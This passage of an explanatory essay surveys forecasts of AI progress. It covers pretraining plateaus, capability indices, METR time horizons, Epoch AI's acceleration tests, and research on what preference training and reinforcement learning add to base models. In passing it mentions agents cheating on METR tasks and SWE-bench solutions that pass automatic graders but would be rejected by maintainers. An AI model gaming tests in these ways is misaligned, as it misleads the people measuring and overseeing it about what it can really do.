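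His scale for base models compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student. The law and security publication Lawfare objected to putting human and machine intelligence on the same axis, because a typical student cannot write a shopping list in iambic pentameter but can almost certainly be trusted not to invent cases for a legal brief. Greenblatt's distinction helps explain the problem, since a model can match a student's exam results with a very different mix of knowledge and reasoning.

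### How far pretraining has to go

People who think trained skill is enough can accept that pretraining may stall, as long as it first produces a base model good enough for later training to add the remaining skills. Suppose researchers could score base models from 0 to 100, and reinforcement learning could turn any model above 70 into a competent AI researcher. Pretraining could then plateau at 75 with little harm, but a plateau at 65 would be a serious obstacle.

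Nobody knows where this threshold is. Aschenbrenner guessed that an AI remote worker would need a base model somewhat better than GPT-4, though possibly not by much. Without a firmer estimate, someone who expected AGI soon mainly because of pretraining should still push their forecast back if pretraining stalls, but the threshold argument is a reason to push it back less.

### The case for continued growth

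Supporters of the continued-growth view deny that pretraining has stalled. They attribute the disappointment of late 2024 to models that had barely been scaled up. Developers had used many of their improvements since GPT-4 to make models cheaper to run. Supporters identify Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, both from late 2025, as the first models to combine much larger pretraining runs with up-to-date reinforcement learning. They estimate that these runs used perhaps 8 to 15 times as much computation as GPT-4's, and that data centres planned for 2028 to 2030 might allow 900 times as much. These are rough estimates by outsiders, because companies rarely publish such figures.

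More computation might not bring more general ability. A base model learns by imitating text, nearly all of it written by people. If a developer enlarges the model without finding better text, the model may reduce its prediction error by memorizing more obscure facts, without reasoning any better. Greenblatt was more optimistic. On Redwood Research's blog in April 2026, he predicted that developers would increase training computation substantially that year, probably mostly in pretraining, and get large returns from it. He thought that judgment outside the areas covered by reinforcement learning came mainly from pretraining, which was advancing two to three times more slowly than AI overall. If he is right, larger base models should show better judgment even in those areas.

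The supporters also have an explanation for why a larger base model sometimes seems no better. Aschenbrenner treated pretraining and unhobbling as substitutes, so that usable ability is roughly their sum. They may instead be complements, so that usable ability is the smaller of the two. Suppose pretraining rises from 5 to 8 while unhobbling remains at 5. Usable ability rises from 10 to 13 if they are substitutes, but if they are complements it stays at 5 until somebody develops post-training suited to the new model. For example, there was little point in teaching GPT-2 to operate a computer, so nobody had the methods ready when a model capable of it arrived.

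This could explain why companies reported disappointing base models while investing in reasoning and computer use. It also makes the continued-growth view harder to test. If researchers gave a large and a small base model identical post-training and found no difference, a supporter could say that old post-training methods had failed to bring out the larger model's advantage. The explanation needs a time limit, after which any ability that nobody has brought out should count as absent.

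*What if LLMs are mostly crystallized intelligence* doubts broader growth, but acknowledges that models seem to be improving gradually in many areas at once and that some of this probably comes from skills that carry over from one area to another.

### Whether another method will be found

Pretraining cannot keep growing at its present rate forever. Aschenbrenner thought that spending, specialized chips and hiring talented researchers would bring one-time gains in the 2020s, and that progress would become a "slow slog" after the early 2030s. Long-term growth in general ability therefore depends on finding new methods as the old ones yield smaller gains.

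Engineers often describe this pattern as a series of stacked S-curves. Each method improves slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as it approaches its limit, but total progress can remain steady if the next method starts improving quickly by the time the last one slows. Supporters point out that the methods so far have been simple ideas: make the model larger, train it on problems with checkable answers, and let it act in a loop with tools. Agents worked badly until developers improved the models and the surrounding software and trained the two together. Obvious candidates for the next step include letting models keep learning while people use them.

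The objection is that this may have been luck. Reasoning models appeared just as larger pretraining runs seemed to be disappointing their developers. If they had taken another three years, people might now see 2024 as the start of a long plateau. A short run of successes also doesn't rule out a considerable risk of failure. If each new method had an 80% chance of arriving in time, the chance that three in a row would all arrive in time would still be about half (0.8³ ≈ 0.51).

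Supporters reply that companies had seen the shortage of text coming for years and were working on several ways around it. In an essay written before o1 appeared, Aschenbrenner named reinforcement learning, synthetic data (training data that models generate) and self-play (a model practising against itself) as ways past the shortage, which makes reasoning models look less like an accident. But he also wrote that there was "a very real chance things stall out", so even a well-informed optimist could not be sure that any of them would work.

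The reply therefore explains why a new method was likely to come, but not why it came when it did. Past progress may have happened because simple methods are good at producing intelligence, so more of them should help. Or those methods may have been good at extracting skills already present in human text, in which case progress could slow once that text runs low. Research budgets are now far larger than when developers first tried reasoning models, which probably shortens the wait for a new method but doesn't guarantee that one exists.

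### The Goodhart Singularity

Reed challenges both views in his essay, although he believes superintelligence is possible. The essay's title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Reed argues that AI systems doing research to improve themselves inside a data centre would keep getting better at their tests without gaining the same ability in the outside world.

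Reed starts from the claim that models become good at what they can practise. Companies build training environments one at a time, and Mechanize, a firm that makes them, says an engineer may spend a week on one that fixes a single observed weakness. Reed takes this as a sign that skills learned through reinforcement learning do not transfer far to other tasks. If they did, he thinks, companies would have shown better evidence of it by now.

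He adds that for most jobs, the data needed for practice does not exist. Programming is an exception because the text of a program is the work itself. The internet contains plenty of advice on negotiating a contract but few complete records of people doing it, and a model that predicts the advice well may still negotiate badly. Even a thousandfold improvement in learning efficiency wouldn't help without relevant data.

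Reed doubts that simulation would get around this, because researchers in the data centre could not tell whether their simulation was accurate. Even in programming, he notes, the people who maintain the software would reject almost half of the SWE-bench solutions that automatic graders accept. He also argues, in a point he associates with the economist Friedrich Hayek, that some of the information a company needs does not exist until it starts selling, because customers reveal what they want by choosing among real products. Reed compares the problem to the board game Twilight Imperium, where he spends weeks planning each game and his plans are useless within about five minutes of meeting real opponents.

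Supporters of the sufficiency view could accept nearly all of this and still expect AI to transform AI research, where companies can practise on their own work. But they could no longer assume that automated AI research would quickly lead to superhuman ability in medicine, war or business. Supporters of the continued-growth view face a different problem. Scores can rise on many tests at once simply because developers have built training environments for each one.

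The argument is weakest on learning after release. A system would not need to master every job in advance if it could learn new ones quickly, as a capable person does. Reed answers that nobody could develop such a learning method without a varied set of real problems to test it on. This seems too strong, because researchers could train a system on some games, sciences and programming languages and test how fast it learns others it had not seen. Success would not prove that the system could learn to run a company, but it would mean more than a higher score on a familiar test.

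His conclusion also depends on how isolated the AI systems are. He thinks they must work throughout the economy before they can become superhuman at most jobs, and companies already sell them to many customers. A reader of the essay suggested that the easiest industries might provide enough varied experience for models to generalize to harder ones. If so, the need for real-world practice would slow progress but not stop it.

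### Where the three views differ

Many people, including Greenblatt and Aschenbrenner, hold a mixture of these views. The table shows each view in its purest form. Its version of the plateau view comes from Ruthenis's *A Bear Case*.

| View | What rises | What stays nearly flat | What matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Reliability on trained tasks, and ease of use | General ability | Whether somebody finds a different approach to AI |
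| Sufficiency | Trained skill, and the length of tasks that agents can complete | Fluid intelligence, at least until AI automates AI research | Whether developers can train models on the most valuable tasks |
| Continued growth | General ability, along with trained skill | Only individual methods, as each reaches its limit | Whether computation keeps growing and new methods arrive in time |

Supporters of the three views disagree about what tests of general ability measure, what post-training adds to a base model, what new modalities add, why action chains are getting longer, and whether any large jumps have occurred since 2024.

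## How general ability is measured and what the trends show

The three views assume that general ability is a quantity that can rise or level off, but it isn't obvious that AI models have such a quantity. If a model improved at law but stalled at geometry, nobody could say whether its general ability had leveled off.

### One factor and what it leaves out

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests are as different as reaction time and general knowledge. Psychologists call the common element *g* and try to estimate it with IQ scores. Lewis (2026) observed in *General capability* that AI models follow a similar pattern, since a model that beats another on one benchmark tends to beat it on the rest.

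A single number summarizes models' benchmark scores better when those scores are more strongly correlated. Suppose researchers test many models on five benchmarks, and every pair of benchmarks has a correlation of 0.6. The largest common factor then accounts for (1 + 4 × 0.6) / 5 = 68% of the variation in standardized scores. The remaining 32% consists of strengths and weaknesses that the common factor does not explain. For example, a model may be better at coding and worse with images than its general level would suggest.

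This remainder matters a great deal for AI. METR reported in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that time horizons had grown exponentially in several fields but stood at very different levels. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. Success rates vary widely even among research tasks inside one company. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its agents succeeded on their own at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve its models.

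The common factor also depends on who takes which tests. Lewis expects that it would look much weaker if people took AI benchmarks or AI models took IQ tests. More importantly, a strong common factor doesn't explain why scores rise together. According to Reed, developers could produce this pattern by training models separately for each kind of test. Supporters of the plateau view can therefore accept that one factor explains most of the variation and say that it measures how much training a model has had, rather than how well it copes with tasks outside that training.

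### How a capability index works

A single benchmark is a poor guide to long-run progress because it can't distinguish between models that all score 0% or all score 100%, even if their abilities differ. Models improve quickly, so each benchmark can tell them apart for only a short time. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by combining many benchmarks. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, publishes an index of this kind, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

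The method comes from item response theory, which psychologists use to compare people who have sat different exams. It gives the chance of a correct answer as

P(correct) = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is its discrimination, which is how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones. When ability equals difficulty, the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. With a = 1, a model one unit above the difficulty succeeds 73% of the time, and a model two units above it succeeds 88% of the time. With a = 2, a model only one unit above the difficulty succeeds 88% of the time.

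The formula lets us compare models that have never taken the same test. Suppose an old model scores 50% on an easy test and a newer one scores 88%. If the easy test has difficulty 0 and both tests have a discrimination of 1, the old model's ability is 0 and the newer one's is 2. The newer model scores 27% on a hard test, which puts it one unit below that test's difficulty, so the difficulty is 3. The newest model takes only the hard test and scores 73%, which puts it one unit above that difficulty, at an ability of 4. The oldest and newest models are therefore 4 units apart, which we can calculate because the middle model took both tests. The formula also predicts that the newest model would score 98% on the easy test and the oldest would score 5% on the hard one.

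Nobody knows the difficulties in advance, so a computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that together best match all the known scores. The ECI treats each benchmark as a single question. Lewis counted about 50 benchmarks and 200 models, with most models tested on only a minority of the benchmarks. That is little data compared with human testing, where hundreds of questions may each have thousands of test-takers.

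Epoch AI then converts the abilities to convenient numbers. On the current scale, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores about 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Under an earlier convention, GPT-5 scored 2.7. Because the scale is arbitrary, ratios between scores have no meaning. A score 15% higher doesn't make GPT-5 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, just as a day at 20°C is not twice as hot as one at 10°C. The gaps between scores may be meaningful, but only if every benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve.

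### How METR fits a time horizon

METR starts with people. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt its tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. For some tasks it relies on experts' estimates instead. Each AI agent then makes six attempts at each task, and reviewers look for runs in which it cheated. Finally, METR fits a curve relating the agent's success to the logarithm of the human time:

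P(success) = σ(α(log h − log t)).

In this formula, t is the length of the task, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and α determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If α is 0.7 and the logarithms are in base 2, an agent with a 50% horizon of two hours has a predicted success rate of 67% on one-hour tasks, 50% on two-hour tasks and 33% on four-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon, a stricter measure of reliability, is about half an hour.

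METR warns against several misreadings of the horizon. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, and agents are usually several times faster on tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as one-hour tasks, not as a single thousand-hour task, because many people could split them up.

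The journalist Timothy Lee described the main results up to early 2026 in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026). The first three columns below use the figures he reported, and the other two are calculated from them.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | Multiple of the one above | Time added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | November 2022 | 30 seconds | – | – |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | 8 | 3.5 minutes |
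| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 10 | 36 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 4.5 | 2 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 4 | 9 hours |

METR once estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months, or slightly more than tripled each year. After METR revised its tasks in January 2026, the forum post *METR Time Horizons* put the recent rate at about tenfold a year. The post projected that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used a sizable share of computing budgets and could no longer expand so quickly.

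The newest figures are the least certain. To measure a model, METR needs some tasks that it can do and some that it can't. Claude Opus 4.6 solved several of the hardest tasks, so the confidence interval for its estimate ran from 5 to 66 hours. Lee quotes METR's David Rein as insisting that the estimate is very noisy. Since May 2026, METR has marked values above 16 hours as unreliable when measured with those tasks, so the chart could not have shown clearly whether growth beyond that point was speeding up or stopping.

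Critics also object to METR's choice of tasks and of the people it timed. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argued that METR had timed a very small and biased sample of its own peers. He noted that its tasks are scored automatically, involve no other agents, rarely require careful use of a limited resource and seldom punish mistakes. METR concedes much of this, and says that its times probably overstate how long an expert already familiar with the work would need. If every time were too long by the same factor, correcting them would shorten the horizons but not change how fast they double. The trend would be wrong only if that factor varied with task length, which is possible because long tasks are harder to time. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objected more simply that a graph of 50% success on software tasks does not measure reliability or general intelligence.

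### Why one measure looks straight and the other exponential

On a chart with a linear scale, the ECI rises in a nearly straight line, with a steeper slope since 2024, while the time horizon curves sharply upwards. A reader who saw only one of these trends might expect either steady improvement or an explosion, depending on which one it was.

Lewis argues that the index and METR's time horizons show essentially the same trend. METR uses the same formula as the index, but with the log of a model's time horizon in place of ability and the log of task length in place of difficulty. A steady rise in the log of the horizon is exponential growth in the horizon itself. Lewis also found that a model's horizon roughly doubled with each additional 6% of METR's tasks it completed. The share of tasks that models complete has risen almost linearly too.

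In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam cites a rule of thumb that a gain of about five ECI points corresponds to a doubling of the 80% horizon. Suppose a company releases two models in succession, each scoring ten points higher than its predecessor. Each release then doubles the horizon twice, so if the company started at 15 minutes, the first release reaches one hour and the second reaches four. Although the two gains are equal on the index, the first adds 45 minutes of task length and the second adds three hours.

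Which of two real releases counts as the larger advance can depend on whether growth in the horizon is measured as a ratio or in minutes. The horizon grew tenfold from GPT-4 to o1, a gain of 36 minutes. It grew only about 2.5-fold from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6, but that was a gain of 426 minutes, from 293 to 719. In minutes, the step to Opus 4.6 was larger than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5, which Lewis thinks nobody would believe about a minor version update.

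Lewis suspects that the exponential trend comes from people rather than AI, because the time a person needs seems to grow exponentially as a task gets harder relative to their ability. An adult recalls 7 × 8 in a second, while a child may take half a minute. The same adult might need weeks with textbooks to answer an exam question that a doctoral student finishes in an afternoon. If so, steady gains in AI ability would appear as exponential gains in human task time. Hours may still be the more useful unit for employers, who pay by the hour. Lewis accepts that this helps the case for hours a little, but he thinks success on METR's tidy tasks is only loosely connected to economic value.

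Lewis concludes that general capability has no natural scale. We can often tell which of two models is better, but we have no unit for saying that one improvement is twice as large as another. This is a much bigger problem for claims that progress has slowed than for claims that a measure has stopped rising. Stretching or compressing a scale cannot turn a flat line into a rising one. But progress could slow in index points and not in hours, so people who claim a slowdown need to explain why equal steps on their measure are the ones that matter.

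### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

Within a single measure, researchers can still ask whether the pace has changed. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) is the most thorough attempt. It examines four measures:

- the ECI;
- the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon;
- an index of mathematical ability, which Epoch AI built from individual questions on several benchmarks using the item response formula above;
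- a similar index built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write machine-learning code with no outside tools and only five attempts to submit a working program.

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. In the table, y is the measure, t is time, and the other letters are fitted parameters.

| Curve | Form | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | y = a + bt | Progress at a constant pace |
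| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning models and other models | A jump, a new pace, or both, with reasoning models |
| Broken line | One line, or two that meet at a date chosen from the data | A possible change of pace at some point |
| Log-augmented line | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | Very gradual acceleration |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | Pace rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)ᵖ, with p above 1 | Acceleration whose strength depends on p |
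| Exponential | y = a + beᶜᵗ | Pace rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | The measure becomes infinite at a finite date |

A flexible curve can match past data closely and still be useless for prediction, so Epoch AI tested the curves on models that were not in the data used to fit them. For the ECI, it first fitted the curves to results up to June 2024 and checked their predictions for later models. It then added the next result and repeated the process until it had used all the data. The main measure was the average size of the errors over the following six months. Epoch AI repeated the work with four ways of preparing the data, including one that used only record-breaking models and one that used only the main numbered releases. It also checked whether removing small parts of the data would change which curve ranked first.

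Three of the four measures clearly accelerated relative to a single straight line fitted from 2023 onwards. Across those three, fitting separate lines to reasoning models and other models predicted best. Reasoning models started above the earlier trend and then improved about two to three times as fast as other models. But several accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so the type of acceleration remains uncertain. Forecasts depend on the type, because a straight line with a new slope and a hyperbola soon diverge.

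Scores on WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted them best. Epoch AI suggests this may be because companies have not directed much reinforcement learning at tasks that allow so few attempts and no tools. The data also covered only about a year before reasoning models, so the analysis could easily have missed a change. The result only weakly supports the plateau view, because scores kept rising at their old pace on the measure that recent training methods should have helped least.

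The three that accelerated rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where programs can check answers and companies have concentrated their training. Epoch AI warns that other work may not have sped up as much. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's own capability index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025, and that METR attached a similar caution to it. These results fit Ruthenis's expectation of large gains on tasks with easily checked answers. Epoch AI's study makes it hard to argue that AI progress as a whole slowed after 2024, but it doesn't show how much of the acceleration spread to other abilities.

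### Could the acceleration come from the tests?

Lewis doubts that the three measures confirm one another. Reasoning models arrived in 2024 along with many new benchmarks, often for mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. The index averages scores on whatever people choose to test. If they add more tests of what new models are trained to do, those models will score above the old trend even if their general ability is growing no faster than before.

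He found some evidence for this in the discriminations, the values of a in the formula. Benchmarks released from 2024 onwards had values about 1.5 times as high as older ones on average, so the same improvement in a model would change its score more on the newer benchmarks. METR's tasks differ in a similar way as they get longer. The shortest are single software actions, while most of the longer ones require a series of actions that all have to go right. A small improvement on each action then produces a large improvement on the whole task, so the horizon's growth can appear to speed up when models move from the short tasks to the long ones.

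METR fits one curve to two kinds of task, so a model can do better on the tasks and still get a lower score. When Lewis altered the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 passed every short task it had actually failed, its estimated horizon fell by about a quarter. Without those failures, the curve is steeper and crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

WeirdML V2 fits Lewis's explanation because it is a single benchmark with relatively low discrimination and no sudden change in its mix of questions, but it fits Epoch AI's explanation equally well. Lewis calls his evidence far from conclusive. Telling the two explanations apart would require running models from before and after 2024 on one fixed set of tasks with a wide range of difficulty, including many that companies do not train for.

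### A measure that did level off

Log-perplexity, a model's average prediction error on text, is another candidate for a single measure, and it doesn't rely on benchmarks. In late 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies use it to compare their base models, and he published a graph of OpenAI's own figures. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, read the graph as showing little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. The larger GPT-4.5 was an exception. Perplexity began to improve again with GPT-5.3, and there was a very large gain by GPT-6.2.

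This measure plateaued from 2023 to late 2025, while the time horizon of OpenAI's leading model rose from 4 minutes to about 6 hours. This is strong evidence that useful ability on checkable tasks can grow enormously with little change in how well the base model predicts text. It supports the first of the original forecast's three claims, that progress can come from other sources. But the plateau ended, which is a reason to doubt that the pattern will continue.

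Supporters of the plateau view may find perplexity an awkward measure. Ruthenis denied that lower perplexity brings much general intelligence, so he could hardly treat flat perplexity as proof that general intelligence had stalled. The scores may also not be comparable, because OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and larger tokens are harder to predict. The philosopher Toby Ord was concerned that the shape of the graph was an artefact, and OpenAI acknowledged that it had tested the models on only a small amount of text. Perplexity also leaves out everything a model gains after pretraining.

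### METR's update of November 2026

METR eventually had to replace tasks that had become too easy for the best models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) reports tests of public models on work relevant to AI research. The added tasks include some that would take people far longer than any in the original set and some that are more open-ended. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the exponential growth continued on work that a program can check.

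The models were much weaker where success depended on judgement. In one test, they had to design new ways of evaluating AI, which is METR's own line of work, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, the models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, who had worked on the study in which agents wrote two rejected conference papers, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results.

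These findings are the best support so far for the idea that trained skill has improved faster than judgement, but they don't establish that judgement has levelled off. A count of zero useful designs, like a benchmark score of 0%, doesn't show whether models came close or were nowhere near, or whether this year's models are better than last year's. METR would need a finer scale, or several more rounds of models, to find a trend. Human grading also makes each result slower and more expensive to obtain, and graders may disagree. Kinniment and colleagues write in their full title that capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

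Companies' records of real work provide a check on both kinds of test, and the latest give more support for continued growth than those OpenAI published in September. OpenAI estimated that its agents' unaided success rate rose between March and October 2026 from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The two gains are almost equal in percentage points, but the gain on the longer tasks is somewhat larger on the logistic scale that the index and the horizon both use.

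Naam used the same company's figures to estimate an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes, with slow growth since June. He estimated nine minutes for Google. As in the earlier data, OpenAI's horizon stays low because its agents sometimes fail even the shortest tasks, although they complete almost half of those that take two to four hours.

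## What helpfulness tuning and reinforcement learning add to a pretrained model

The agents in OpenAI's records had all gone through extensive post-training, and supporters of the three views disagree about what that training did. If it only makes existing ability easier to use, its benefits should shrink once developers have brought out most of what a base model can do. The base model would not limit the benefits in this way if post-training creates new ability.

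### How preference training works

In helpfulness tuning, a reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of answers. Developers usually assume that the chance of someone preferring answer A to answer B depends on the difference between the two rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)).

Here r is the reward, and σ is the same S-shaped function as in the formula for a capability index. The formula therefore predicts that people will choose an answer 73% of the time if its reward is one unit higher than the other answer's. Training adjusts the rewards until these predictions fit people's choices as closely as possible.

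The assistant then learns to produce answers with higher rewards, while a penalty discourages it from moving too far from the starting model. The best balance between the two gives each answer a new probability of

p_new = p_old × exp(r/β) / Z,

where β sets the strength of the penalty and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose a customer asks what a clause in her insurance policy means, and the starting model gives a curt answer 90% of the time and a clear one 10% of the time. If the clear answer's reward is 3 units higher and β is 1, the model will now give it 69% of the time. The customer gets a much better assistant, although the starting model could already write the clear answer.

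In *The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning*, Lv, Sun and colleagues (2025) use this kind of reasoning to argue that preference training cannot extend a model's capabilities, because an answer with a probability of zero stays at zero whatever its reward. They reach the same conclusion about direct preference optimization, a popular method that trains the assistant directly on the pairs of answers, without a separate reward model.

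The argument is weaker than it sounds because Lv and colleagues count a model as capable of an answer if it gives that answer any probability above zero. A language model normally gives every possible token at least a tiny probability. If a proof is 500 tokens long and the model has a one-half chance of choosing each token correctly, it will write the whole proof about once in 10¹⁵⁰ attempts, yet this definition counts it as already able to prove the theorem. In practice, it matters how rare a good answer is before training.

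Helpful answers are usually not rare in a pretrained model's output. In the comparison Aschenbrenner cited, people liked a small version of InstructGPT, which OpenAI introduced in 2022, as much as an untuned model over 100 times larger. Tuning had taught the small model to respond to requests without giving it a hundred times more knowledge.

Preference training can make a model worse at reasoning. Two solutions to the same equation may share most of their lines, so training against the wrong one can also make the right one less likely. Lv and colleagues found that direct preference optimization lowered the probability of both the preferred and the rejected answers, and they think this may make models worse at mathematics.

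Preference scores are also sensitive to style. AlpacaEval 2.0 uses an AI judge to compare a model's answers to 805 everyday requests with those of GPT-4 Turbo. It adjusts the result for length so that a model can't win just by writing more. Even so, in *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) raised one base model's score from 1.6 to 2.9 without training it, by changing how the software selected its words. Reinforcement learning on mathematics raised the same model's score to 2.4. A better score on this test therefore isn't evidence that a model has learned anything about being helpful.

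### Counting repeated attempts

Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks rewards correct answers rather than popular ones, so a higher score after it is better evidence of new ability. But the trained model may simply be giving, more reliably, answers that the base model gave now and then. Researchers try to distinguish these possibilities with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is right. If every attempt has an independent probability p of success, then

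pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A base model that solves a problem in 5% of attempts has about a 96% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts (1 − 0.95⁶⁴). If training raises its first-attempt success rate from 5% to 90%, the model may only have become more reliable at something it could already do.

Nobody knows p in advance, so researchers generate a larger number of answers, n, and count the correct ones, c. They calculate the chance that k answers picked at random from the n include at least one correct answer. This chance is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. If 2 answers out of 10 are correct, pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or about 53%. A benchmark's pass@k score is the average over all its problems.

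Training can raise a model's chance of solving a problem in one attempt (pass@1) while lowering its chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts (pass@64). Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each of two problems, and training makes it always solve one and never solve the other. Its average pass@1 rises from 5% to 50%, but its average pass@64 falls from 96% to 50%.

### Where the base model overtakes the trained one

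*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and problems with images. Each model had up to 1,024 attempts at each problem. In all three areas, the trained models solved more problems with one attempt or a few, but the starting models overtook them after tens or hundreds. On one set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved around 9% more problems than its trained version within 128 attempts.

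In another experiment, Yue and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 difficult mathematics problems and tested it on 821 others. The table gives the percentage of problems it solved.

| Training steps | Practised problems, 1 attempt | Practised problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
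| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Training almost tripled the model's first-attempt score on new problems, but slightly reduced the number it could solve in 256 attempts. After training step 150, its first-attempt score rose 16 points on the problems it had trained on but only 3 on the new ones, so most of the later improvement did not carry over even to similar mathematics.

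The evidence that training failed to widen the range of problems a model can solve is stronger than the evidence that it narrowed that range. Yue and colleagues tried six training algorithms in shorter runs. With 256 attempts at the new problems, these models scored between 67.0% and 69.7%, and three of them scored slightly above the base model's 69.1%.

Yue and colleagues checked whether the base model had guessed the right numbers by luck, which is possible with hundreds of attempts. They read its reasoning on the hardest grade-school problems it had solved and found at least one valid solution for 24 of 25. Luck is also very unlikely to explain the programming results, because a solution has to pass a whole set of tests. On the 30 problems of a 2024 American mathematics competition, a base model solved 23 at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all of which were among the 23.

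The training method helps explain these results. In group relative policy optimization, the algorithm behind most of these models, the model makes several attempts at a problem, and each attempt gets a score of

A = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

If one of eight attempts is right, it scores about 2.6 and the seven wrong ones score about −0.4 each. Training then makes the right one more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight are wrong, their results all equal the average and the model learns nothing from the problem, because the method can only reinforce solutions the model finds itself.

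Distillation doesn't have this limit, because the model learns from a stronger model's solutions. Yue and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, beat its base model at every number of attempts tested. Post-training can thus add abilities that a model lacked, but this doesn't explain how the strongest models, which have no better teacher, gain theirs.

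### Matching the trained model without training

If reinforcement learning mainly makes a model's most likely solutions even more likely, software should be able to do the same without training. Karan and Du tested this with a method called power sampling. It raises the probability of every complete answer to the fourth power, so an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely.

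Low-temperature sampling, a simpler and older method, sharpens the probabilities of each token separately, which can lead the model into a bad choice. Suppose a model can open an answer in two ways. The first opening has one continuation, with a probability of 0.4, and the second has three, with a probability of 0.2 each. Squaring the probabilities of the openings favours the second, by 0.36 to 0.16, but squaring the probabilities of the complete answers and adding them up for each opening favours the first, by 0.16 to 0.12. In a mathematical solution, for example, a common opening may lead only to weak arguments.

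No computer could list every possible answer, so Karan and Du's software approximates the result. It writes a block of text, chooses a random point, rewrites everything after that point, and decides whether to keep the new version by comparing the probabilities of the two. It does this ten times before it moves on to the next block. It never learns whether an answer is correct. These are the results, in percent, for one 7-billion-parameter model:

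| Method | Competition mathematics | Programming | Science questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, ordinary sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Base model, low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| Base model, power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| After reinforcement learning on mathematics | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |

Power sampling produces a single answer, so nobody has to pick out the right one, as pass@k requires. The base model's ability was therefore usable in practice, though using it meant generating almost nine times as many tokens.

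Ruthenis doubted that gains from reinforcement learning on one task carry over to others. In these results, training on mathematics raised the model's programming score from 32.9% to 53.7%, but low-temperature sampling without any training raised it to 51.2%. Most of the apparent transfer may therefore come from the model choosing its most likely words more consistently.

Karan and Du's most dramatic result is that power sampling far outperformed reinforcement learning on Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model. This result is less informative because reinforcement learning had hardly improved the model's mathematics and had made its programming worse.

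### What changes inside the model

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, looked inside a 1.5-billion-parameter model for the effects of training. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into simpler features. One feature might be active at the start of each new step in a solution. The researchers trained a single autoencoder on the activity of the base model and its later versions, so that each feature kept the same meaning in every version.

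Most of the change was in about ten features near the model's output. Training strengthened features for arithmetic signs, the edges of mathematical notation and the breaks between steps. It weakened features for the people, objects and units in a problem.

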